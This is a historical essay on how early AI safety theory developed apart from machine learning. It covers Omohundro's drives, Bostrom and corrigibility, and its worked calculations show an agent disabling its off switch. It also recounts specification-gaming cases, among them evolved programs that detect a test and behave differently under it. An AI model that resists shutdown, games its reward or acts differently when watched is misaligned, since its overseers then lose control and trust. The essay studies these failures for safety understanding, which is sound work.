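The leading AI textbooks of the period almost entirely excluded neural networks. In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s boom, Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely adopted textbook was by Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory for many years. Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the two areas that people now associate most closely with neural networks, but his book never mentioned them. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became its main rival, gave neural networks two sentences. Rich wrote of attempts to build learning programs from random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success", and said she would therefore not discuss the approach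 further.

Winston's case also shows that this view is usually stated too strongly. A specialist in machine learning ran the most prominent AI laboratory in the world, so symbolic AI had pushed out only one kind of learning, the kind that adjusts numerical weights. That was still the kind that mattered for Wiener's argument, because nobody chooses the weights. A program that learns by adding explicit symbolic rules may also surprise its maker, who can at least read the rules.

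### Expelled, or always separate?

Aaron Mendon-Plasek, a historian of machine learning, offers a different account, in which learning researchers were not expelled from AI because the two groups had never been one. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that AI, cybernetics and pattern recognition were already distinct though overlapping communities by the mid-1950s. Pattern recognition researchers wanted machines to learn from examples how to sort messy data into categories. In 1955, for instance, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen worked on a program to tell a printed A from a printed O, a task they chose because it was harder than recognizing straight lines and easier than recognizing faces. The program had to handle shapes they had not anticipated, so they had it learn which features separated the two letters. Many pattern recognition researchers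 came from electrical engineering, and according to Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, they went on to seek a discipline of their own, with its own conferences, jobs and funding, which suggests that the separation was partly their own choice.

Recollections by Allen Newell, who worked in the field at the time, support both accounts. Mendon-Plasek (2021), in the lecture *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning…*, cites Newell's 1982 remark that machine learning researchers had split from the future AI community by 1955. Olazaran quotes Newell as recalling that through the early 1960s everyone interested in mechanical minds knew one another's work and went to the same conferences, and that the field did not finish dividing until around 1965. The two recollections are compatible if there were separate groups that still talked to each other.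 In the 1960s the groups stopped talking, and one of them kept both the name "artificial intelligence" and the larger grants.

Wiener was alarmed that learning machines could behave in ways nobody had foreseen, but the pattern recognition researchers welcomed this. Selfridge hoped that learning programs would develop actions their creators had neither programmed nor foreseen, and that these would help with decisions too complex for people to understand fully. In a 1949 report, the British physicist Donald MacKay imagined a machine that would develop "purposes" of its own depending on its history. He later described originality and prejudice as characteristic of a human mind, and hoped that a machine with similar quirks would produce surprising hypotheses. Researchers who saw unforeseen behaviour as the point of a learning machine had less reason to treat it as a hazard, and this attitude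 would have kept them away from Wiener's question even if symbolic AI had never triumphed.

### Learning returns

Neural network research survived the 1970s in neuroscience and psychology, more strongly in Europe than in the United States. Even Lighthill gave it as much attention as he gave symbolic AI, though he concluded that neural network research belonged with psychology and neurobiology.

The solution to the training problem came to wide notice through psychology too. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* in 1986 on what researchers now call backpropagation. The difficulty with hidden units had been deciding which weights to blame for a wrong answer, when an input can reach the output by many routes. Backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the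 output. The network first computes its answer, and the program measures the error *E*. Working backwards from the output layer by layer, it then uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much *E* would change with each weight *w*. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (∂*E*/∂*w*)

where *η* sets the size of the step. Repeated many times, this can find useful weights for hidden units that nobody has designed. Papert describes a small network that learned XOR in this period after 2,232 rounds of training. He left it open whether one should be impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. Either way, a network had now learned the textbook example of what a single layer cannot do.

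Symbolic AI was also losing its dominance for other reasons, and the collapse of expert systems left room for new methods. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. At IBM, a group under Fred Jelinek had stopped writing rules for speech recognition and instead trained a statistical model on large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust defence. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to run overnight for each sentence. IBM did not consider this work AI. By about 1992 the statistical approach had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing language.

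The two kinds of probabilistic system differed in how well people could understand them, which bears on control. In Pearl's networks, human experts define the relationships, so a person can follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. The weights in a system like IBM's don't correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, and the system can't produce an explanation of its output. Probabilistic systems that relied on training therefore brought back the loss of understanding that Wiener had described in 1960.

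Mendon-Plasek (2022), in *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995*, argues that AI adopted these methods because the field's values changed, not because the methods performed better. The results in speech and parsing make that hard to accept as a complete explanation, but it helps explain the timing. Neural networks themselves remained marginal until the 2010s, long after AI researchers had stopped considering them disreputable.

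In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard undergraduate textbook. It gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. Its unifying theme was the intelligent agent, anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The simplest agents, such as thermostats, only react, while the most sophisticated choose the action with the best expected result given the information they have. The definition of an agent applies equally to hand-written programs and programs that learn from data.

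### Timing and the missing link

The exclusion of learning research fits the start of the division better than the AI winters do, because the main neural network groups broke up in the second half of the 1960s, just as the two communities were drifting apart. How far the exclusion caused the division has to be inferred, since Haigh, Olazaran and Mendon-Plasek write about the borders of AI and not about fears of losing control. The inference is reasonable, because someone who learned AI from Winston or Rich would have had little reason to expect that the most capable systems would one day be networks that learned their weights from data instead of having them set by programmers.

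The view explains less well why learning researchers did not ask what happens when a learning machine has the wrong goal. Losing the name "AI" did not stop them from asking, and they had the right machines to study. They may have overlooked the question partly because of their tasks. A program that mistakes an O for an A does little harm, and nobody needs a theory of control to deal with it. Symbolic AI researchers had grand ambitions but mostly worked with programs whose rules people could read. After the split, neither group combined the ambitions and the learning machines that together made up Wiener's problem.

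If exclusion alone had kept safety thinking away from learning systems, the two should have begun to meet in the 1990s, when learning was respectable again, but they did not. The textbook still gave neural networks only one chapter in 27, and a newcomer in 1995 had no strong reason to bet on them. But the obstacle by then was the networks' modest results, since symbolic AI was no longer keeping anyone from studying them. The textbook also offered people who wanted to reason about very capable machines a rational agent they could analyse without knowing how anyone would build it. Safety writers adopted this model, which was more convenient for their purpose than a neural network.

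## Safety theory written about ideal agents

Much of the early theory about how a very capable rational agent might go wrong came from internet mailing lists. One of these was Extropians, a list for futurists who hoped that technology would greatly extend human lives and abilities. In September 1998 a member, Emmanuel Charpentier, suggested there that neural networks, though still simple, would come to show memory, analogy and intuition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer, disagreed. *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998) called both symbolic AI and connectionism, the neural network approach, "flat wrong". He took connectionism to be the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that it "has to be caught in a neural net". He thought people would have to program thought by hand, with a lot of hard work. He was designing a "seed AI", a program meant to improve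 itself, whose upper level would use ordinary algorithms much as a person uses a pocket calculator.

Two years later Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Burden, the institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI, and only later turned from speeding up the development of such systems to studying their dangers. Its main early publication was a design study of nearly book length, released in 2001. Before the official launch, Yudkowsky sent an "open commentary" version to the Extropians mailing list. He asked members to check its index of common questions first because he had already heard so many.

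Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) recall in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that AI safety was usually called "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI" before about 2010, and that in its early days people regarded the field as science fiction or pseudoscience.

### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make real-world plans and act to benefit people without harming them. He divided the design problem into content (getting particular decisions right), acquisition (being able to learn what a friendly decision is) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought only structure was specific to Friendly AI. In his view, programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content. A list of prohibitions would preserve those mistakes, but a system that wanted to find and correct them could recover.

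The system Yudkowsky described gives each option a desirability score and chooses the highest-scoring one. In his simplest diagram, acting scores 23.75 and not acting scores 8.94, so the system acts. Each step's score comes from the goals it serves, whereas Samuel's checkers program learned how to score its moves.

Yudkowsky replaced part of this theory three years later. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agree. In it he joked that the text should not become "dreadfully obsolete until late June", when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days. Burden reports that Yudkowsky also considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. He was clearly willing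 to change his mind, but he did so by rethinking the problem, as there was no machine whose behaviour could have forced him to.

### The case for ignoring how the machine works

Yudkowsky defended his approach with a comparison from engineering. A careful accountant forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. For Friendly AI, being careful meant assuming that a system would improve itself to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that nobody could shut it down, and that it could probably hide hostile thoughts from its programmers.

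One assumption he considered too comfortable was that a system made of neural networks it could not read would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals, so programmers could still change the system. He thought designers should instead prepare for a system that understood its goals completely. He also argued from the stakes that a traffic-control AI could kill a few million drivers and pedestrians while a transhuman one could kill billions, so by simple arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the second disaster deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He did not accept the arithmetic as exact, but he thought the general point was right.

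Yudkowsky believed that very fast self-improvement was the most likely outcome, as well as the prudent one to plan for. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this at length in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explicitly applied his argument to intelligent systems of any design in a talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. Omohundro said he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers had built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all of them "are subject to the same kinds of pressures". Nick Bostrom similarly defined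 a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and deliberately left open how anyone would build it.

Writing about ideal agents was reasonable for people who did not know which research programme would succeed. A theory tied to the expert systems of 1985 would have been useless by 1995. But the resulting claims applied only to systems that were, in Omohundro's phrase, "sufficiently powerful". If a real program showed none of the predicted behaviour, a defender could always answer that it was not powerful enough yet.

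### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Its example is a chess-playing robot, chosen because it sounds harmless. Later writers speak of instrumental goals, which are worth having because they help with almost any final goal.

The argument begins with a chess-playing robot that can modify itself. More efficient algorithms would help it in every future game, so it has a strong reason to adopt them. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would spoil everything it did afterwards, as judged by its current goal. The robot therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is before it modifies itself, even if its programmers buried that goal in a complicated algorithm.

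Inconsistent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will pay to travel from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and will end up where they started with less money. In markets and under natural selection, such inconsistencies do harm when a competitor exploits them. Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would also remove the ones that nobody had exploited yet. He relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. In his summary, an agent that others cannot exploit in this way must behave as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to each outcome and a probability to each way things might turn out, and then chose the action with the highest average utility.

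The remaining drives follow from the robot's goal of winning chess games. It will protect its utility function, because it will win more games if winning remains its goal. It will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

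Omohundro allowed exceptions to his claim that a machine would protect its utility function from change. It might delete part of a large utility function that it never expected to use, or adopt a taste for revenge to deter attackers. He also described a chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in a register that counts its wins. The robot can stop playing and simply increase the number, which is an extreme case of reward hacking. His remedy was to write the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, which is sound advice but very hard to follow for any goal less clearly defined than winning at chess.

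The theorem supports less of this argument than it first appears to. It concerns whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not what they are. A machine that always lets people turn it off can satisfy the theorem as well as one that resists. The resistance comes from the further assumption that the machine cares only about winning games.

### Coffee and the off switch

A small calculation shows how the self-protection drive works. An ideal agent, which always picks the action with the highest expected utility, assigns a utility of 1 to fetching a cup of coffee and 0 to everything else. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it gets the coffee. It can disable the switch first, with a utility penalty of 0.01. Its expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it, so it disables the switch.

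- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The agent disables the switch even though it places no value on survival itself. In general, an agent does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of shutdown times the value of the task exceeds the utility lost by disabling it. For a task worth 1, if disabling the switch loses 0.01, any chance of shutdown above 1% is enough. If disabling it lost 0.2, this agent would leave the switch alone, so the danger grows as a system becomes able to interfere more easily.

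A publisher's press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, quotes Omohundro's later reply to roboticists who tell nervous visitors that they can always unplug the machine. He asked them to consider being unplugged from the robot's side, since an unplugged robot "cannot play or win any games of chess". The coffee calculation illustrates the same point with numbers.

A machine learning researcher in 2010 could have checked the arithmetic in a minute but found nothing in it to test. Suppose she was training a classifier to tell cats from dogs. It took in an image and produced one of two labels, so it couldn't disable anything. It also had no representation of a switch, or of the fact that it was running on a computer. Burden points out that such systems do minimise their expected error on a set of examples. But the training procedure does the minimising. The finished classifier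 does not look for actions that would lower its error, and switching it off does not count as an error.

She could have gone further and written a simulated world with a coffee machine and an off switch, since some learning programs of the time did choose actions. But if she had written the numbers above into the simulation, a competent learner would have disabled the switch because she had made that the best action. The simulation would have confirmed the arithmetic, but it could not have shown whether a system built for some practical purpose would ever be in that position.

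Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) raises a related objection, that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches through chess moves, and unplugging the computer is not a chess move. The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was talking about a kind of robot that nobody had built, one that can reason about its own hardware.

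### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom collected these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought them to a much wider audience. The book's reasoning depends on two claims, which Burden sets out. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, is compatible with any goal. It implies that a machine clever enough to outwit us would not necessarily be wise enough to treat us well. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's more general version of Omohundro's drives. If both claims are true, designers cannot count on a harmless-sounding goal to keep a superintelligence harmless, or on the machine to improve the goal.

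His best-known example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it can make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop its overseers from interfering. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar case in 2001, in which an AI converts the Solar System into computing hardware to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Russell and Norvig's textbook credited a version of that idea to Marvin Minsky.

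Bostrom argued that asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown would not solve the problem, because the system could never be completely certain it had made a million. It might have miscounted, or a gamma ray might have corrupted its memory. Each recount raises the probability of success slightly, so the system has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. A designer could patch this too, for instance by telling it to stop once it is 99% sure. Burden grants that repeated patching might eventually make the task safe, but notes that paperclips are a simple case that nobody really cares about. It is much harder to think of every bad way to fulfill a request such as ending world hunger.

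Burden also questions the approach's assumption that intelligent systems act like ideal agents. Humans are the most generally intelligent species we know of, but they do not obviously act to maximise a utility function. Acting like an ideal agent is therefore not necessary for human-level intelligence, though this leaves open what a superintelligence would do.

### Corrigibility

An ideal agent may resist shutdown because shutdown is worth nothing to it. Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues formally studied whether designers could solve this by giving shutdown some value. They used the word corrigibility for a system's readiness to let its overseers correct it. According to Burden's summary of the result, any value that designers assign to letting someone press the shutdown button has bad consequences.

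To see why, suppose the coffee agent receives a utility *s* whenever somebody switches it off, and that it can provoke people into doing so. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.9 + 0.1*s*, and disabling it is still worth 0.99.

| Value of shutdown, *s* | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Provoke a shutdown | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Disables the switch |
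| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | Has no preference between coffee and shutdown |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 2 | Gets itself switched off |

In the middle row, the agent no longer has a reason to touch the switch, but the payment for shutdown gives it a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Suppose it can try for two cups of coffee, worth 2, with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of breaking the coffee machine and getting nothing. Without the payment, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 it gets from one certain cup. With the payment, the agent can provoke a shutdown and collect 1 whenever the gamble fails, so the gamble is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, and the agent takes it. Burden makes the general point that an agent indifferent to shutdown has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

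This was real progress on Wiener's problem, because it turned a worry about obedient machines into a precise explanation of why an obvious fix fails. The result was a proof that anyone could check with pen and paper, so machine learning researchers had no experiment to repeat.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks and the tank story

By 2008 Yudkowsky had developed his mailing-list complaint about neural networks into a fuller argument. He made part of it in a blog post of 17 November 2008, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* summarises as the view that logical and connectionist AI are "just two different designs out of many possible ones". People outside the field would ask him whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if those were the only options. He thought neural network enthusiasts had exploited this supposed choice to turn every failure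 of logical AI into an argument for networks. He pointed out that a computer stops working when someone pulls out its power cord, but that this does not mean everything else about the computer was wrong.

He added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though he said this alone proved nothing. He did not prefer the older, rule-based approach, which he thought would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a logical system, because more of the real work happened on the computer, where he could look at it.

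He also used the history of backpropagation to argue for starting safety work early. The method seemed so simple in retrospect that he would have guessed it took researchers a couple of hours to get there from the perceptron, but by his count it took them 17 years. He thought people who said that AI was 30 years away, and that a theory of Friendliness could therefore wait, were underestimating how long even simple ideas take to discover.

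His other objection was that people could train a system without understanding what it had learned. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He called the early belief that neural networks would be intelligent "wishful thinking probably more analogous to alchemy than civil engineering", and he told a story about tanks to show what can go wrong without that understanding.

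In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 50 of each kind. It then sorted the other 100 correctly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* explains that the story was meant to show the danger of giving an advanced AI its goals by training it on examples. The goal it learned might match the intended one in every test and then diverge once conditions changed.

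The story may not be true. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 version of the chapter, Yudkowsky added a note that it "may be apocryphal" and that he had found no first-hand report. But he maintained that failures of this type were a serious concern for anyone building networks. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) gives reasons for doubt, and a 2017 update points to a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker still cited the failure as fact in 2016.

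*Machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Ed Fredkin gives one account of the tank story's origin. He remembered a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described training a network to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin pointed out that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned the difference in light. This reverses the weather in Yudkowsky's version. If Fredkin remembered correctly, the story began as a suggestion from the audience, and perhaps no one ever tested a network in the field and saw it fail.

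The tank story, unlike the off-switch argument, describes a failure that a machine learning laboratory in 2008 could have tested for in an afternoon, by training a classifier on photographs with a misleading background. Yudkowsky relied on an anecdote instead, which made his point easier to dismiss. In a reply published with the 2012 chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen recalled hearing the story more than 25 years earlier, and wrote that if the advice was not to rely on backpropagation, it was "hardly news". Bill Hibbard, who had read a draft, objected that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. In 2004 he had proposed a system with two learning layers. The first would learn to recognise happiness, using people's agreement as its training signal, and the second would learn how to act, using the happiness recognised by the first. A few people interested in safety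 were therefore thinking about learning machines throughout this period.

### How symbolic the theory was

The sources do not support classing safety writers' work with symbolic AI, even though those writers paid little attention to neural networks. Yudkowsky rejected symbolic AI in 1998 and again in 2008. *Creating Friendly AI* tells readers not to worry about the "classical-AI look" of its diagrams, since a box labelled as a goal might stand for a whole complex of memories and experiences. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides the mind into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, a framework that draws on evolutionary psychology. By the time of his Edge profile, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, his main interest was a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own source code.

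Safety theory was closer to the mainstream AI of the 1990s than its origins on mailing lists suggest. Its mathematics came from decision theory and Bayesian probability, which were already respected tools in AI. Russell and Norvig had built their textbook around an agent that uses them. Yudkowsky used Bayesian networks as his example of a method that was neither logical nor connectionist.

Safety theory about ideal agents shared one assumption with symbolic AI, that people can write down a system's goal and the system can keep it in readable form. Omohundro thought it critical for a machine to represent its utility function explicitly, and he expected self-improving machines to do this even if their designers had not. Programmers who train a neural network write down a measure of success, but not the goal, if any, that the trained network ends up with. This difference later raised the question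 of how well the older arguments apply to such networks.

Allen's main criticism was that the theory ignored how engineers work. They start from existing platforms, which they repeatedly test and refine. He suspected that the risks of superhuman AI would depend on whether it came from explicit reasoning or from "implicit, bottom-up processes", and thought that some knowledge of current engineering was crucial for judging them. He also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004. The chapter was a version of one drafted in 2006, which partly excuses this, but it appeared in the year that deep learning began to advance rapidly.

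## The view that there was too little computing power to study the problem

Colin Allen's advice to learn from current engineering was hard to follow before about 2012, because no learning system could yet do very much. On this view, that was because computers were too weak to train a system whose misbehaviour mattered. People who worried about control could therefore only speculate, and nothing worried the researchers who were building learning machines.

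### Why safety research might need capable systems

Many of the failures that safety writers feared can happen only in a system with considerable abilities. To hide hostile plans from its programmers, a system must have plans and some representation of what the programmers can see. To resist shutdown, it must be able to represent its off switch and act on it, which a classifier of cats and dogs cannot do. If such abilities come only from training on a very large scale, nobody could have run the important experiments in 1995.

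The best neural networks of the 1990s support this argument. Backpropagation needed a lot of computing power and data, and its first high-profile success, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, was at reading handwritten digits. Bell Labs began that work in the mid-1980s with ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and designed special chips for neural networks. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. The worst harm such a network could do was to cost somebody money by misreading a digit.

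The timing of safety research also fits this view. Burden thinks that it became more experimental after 2014 partly because deep learning showed what advanced AI might look like. He also points out that Claude Shannon described language models, which predict the next word of a text, many decades ago. They became general-purpose systems only when new network designs and better hardware let researchers train much larger ones. Researchers cannot test whether a system follows the spirit of an ordinary English instruction until a system can follow such instructions at all.

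### How training compute grew

Researchers measure training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a system, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI systems, explains how to count them. In a forward pass, the network turns one input into an answer. This takes about two FLOP per connection, one to multiply by the weight and one to add the result. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, so

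training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × number of passes through the examples

The small network that solves XOR with one hidden unit has five connections, so each training step takes about 30 FLOP.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of the computing power used to train 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that its growth sped up sharply around 2010. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

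| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All milestone systems | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022 | Milestone systems of ordinary size | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015–2022 | Exceptionally large systems | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | about 5 months | 5 times |

Over ten years, training compute grows about 50-fold at the early rate and about two-million-fold at the later one. Sevilla and colleagues based the early rate on only 19 systems, chosen partly for their fame, and counted only the final training run of each. Their ranges for the doubling time, 17 to 29 months for the early period and 4 to 9 months for the later one, do not overlap, so the change of pace is real even if neither number is exact.

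### AlexNet

AlexNet made the new pace famous. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in an image recognition competition in 2012. The competition used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs that people had labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Entrants had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test image, and it made an error if none was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

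AlexNet had eight trainable layers and about 60 million weights. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so the network could detect a feature such as an edge wherever it appeared. Training took between five and six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. The team wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

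Epoch AI's rule gives an estimate of AlexNet's training compute. One forward pass took about 1.45 billion FLOP, and the team went through the training images about 90 times:

3 × (1.45 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

An estimate based on the hardware is nearly the same. Each card could perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. If both cards ran at 30% of that speed for five and a half days, they performed about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

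The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is the one for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratio between the two is

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4.7 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

or about a billion. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would have needed some 16 million years to do the same amount of arithmetic. Companies do not always publish these figures, so a newer model may have used more.

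AlexNet itself used far more computing power than earlier researchers had. Extending the trend of Sevilla and colleagues back from 2010 gives about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a typical milestone system of 1994, roughly a millionth of what AlexNet used. Nobody in 1994 could train anything like a modern language model, so experiments that need one had to wait.

### Hardware or budgets?

The same figures show that weak chips were only part of the obstacle. Until 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, which suggests that researchers spent roughly the same amount on each training run. Since then, it has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI attributes the recent growth to more chips, longer training and better processors, and reports that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. Companies could have spent more on training earlier if they had expected it to be profitable.

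Sevilla and colleagues also doubt that 2012 was the turning point. Researchers had written about using graphics cards for large learning systems as early as 2005, and had trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. By 2010 there were networks about as deep as AlexNet. The leading speech recognition laboratories adopted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before the ImageNet result. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the exceptionally large systems that began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015 to a drastic change in funding. They cite a rough estimate that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, cost $35 million.

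The necessary computing power did not exist in 1975 or 1995, but by 2008 the obstacle was increasingly that few people thought large networks were worth the money. A bigger problem with the argument is that it assumes researchers could learn nothing about safety from small systems. Several cheap experiments from the 1990s show that they could.

### Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, described simulated creatures that he had bred rather than designed. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small network that controlled its joints. Sims typically began with 300 random creatures, scored each on a task in simulated physics, kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. After 50 to 100 rounds, the best creatures could swim, crawl or hop.

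When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories by the researchers involved, describes how the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. The long fall gave them a high speed without any legs, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims corrected this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring it.

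In water, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast. Sims's program calculated motion in steps, so these fast movements built up errors that pushed the creatures forward at impossible speeds. When he scored creatures on jumping, some knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. His project page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a video of "bloopers" that shows such cheating.

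Wiener had described this kind of fault in 1960. Sims had a working example, which did not require an enormous computer. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors of his employer's supercomputer, a Connection Machine. Within a few years other researchers were repeating his results on standard PCs, as *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes.

Sims's case was not unusual. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entry, a neural network trained by simulated evolution, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In the same year Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller to brake aircraft landing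 on a carrier. He got near-perfect scores almost at once, because the controllers applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and came out as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

The case closest to modern safety worries came from Charles Ofria, who was studying small self-copying programs. He wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed flat for a while, then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. The programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a fraction of them still passed the test. He eventually solved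 the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. All this happened even though the programs had no notion of a test or an experimenter, because Ofria had removed every mutant that looked fast during the test and left the ones that were fast only outside it.

Lehman and colleagues explain that results like these did not become a subject of their own because researchers saw them as obstacles. They fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the result they had been after, and told the story in talks as comic relief. The fixes were usually easy, which made the failures seem minor. Sims even considered it an advantage of his method that nobody had to understand how an evolved creature worked. Feldt's result did help start a field, but it was search-based software engineering, which applies methods such as simulated evolution to programmers' problems, including finding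 bugs.

Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often such failures happened. However, they think a badly chosen score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, physicists in Copenhagen, published an experiment in which a reinforcement learning program learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. The program would have learned very slowly if it had been rewarded only for arriving, because an untrained program almost never reaches the goal by chance. They therefore added a smaller reward for moving towards the goal, a technique known as reward shaping. At first they did not penalise moving away, and the program learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting a reward on the half of each circle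 that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

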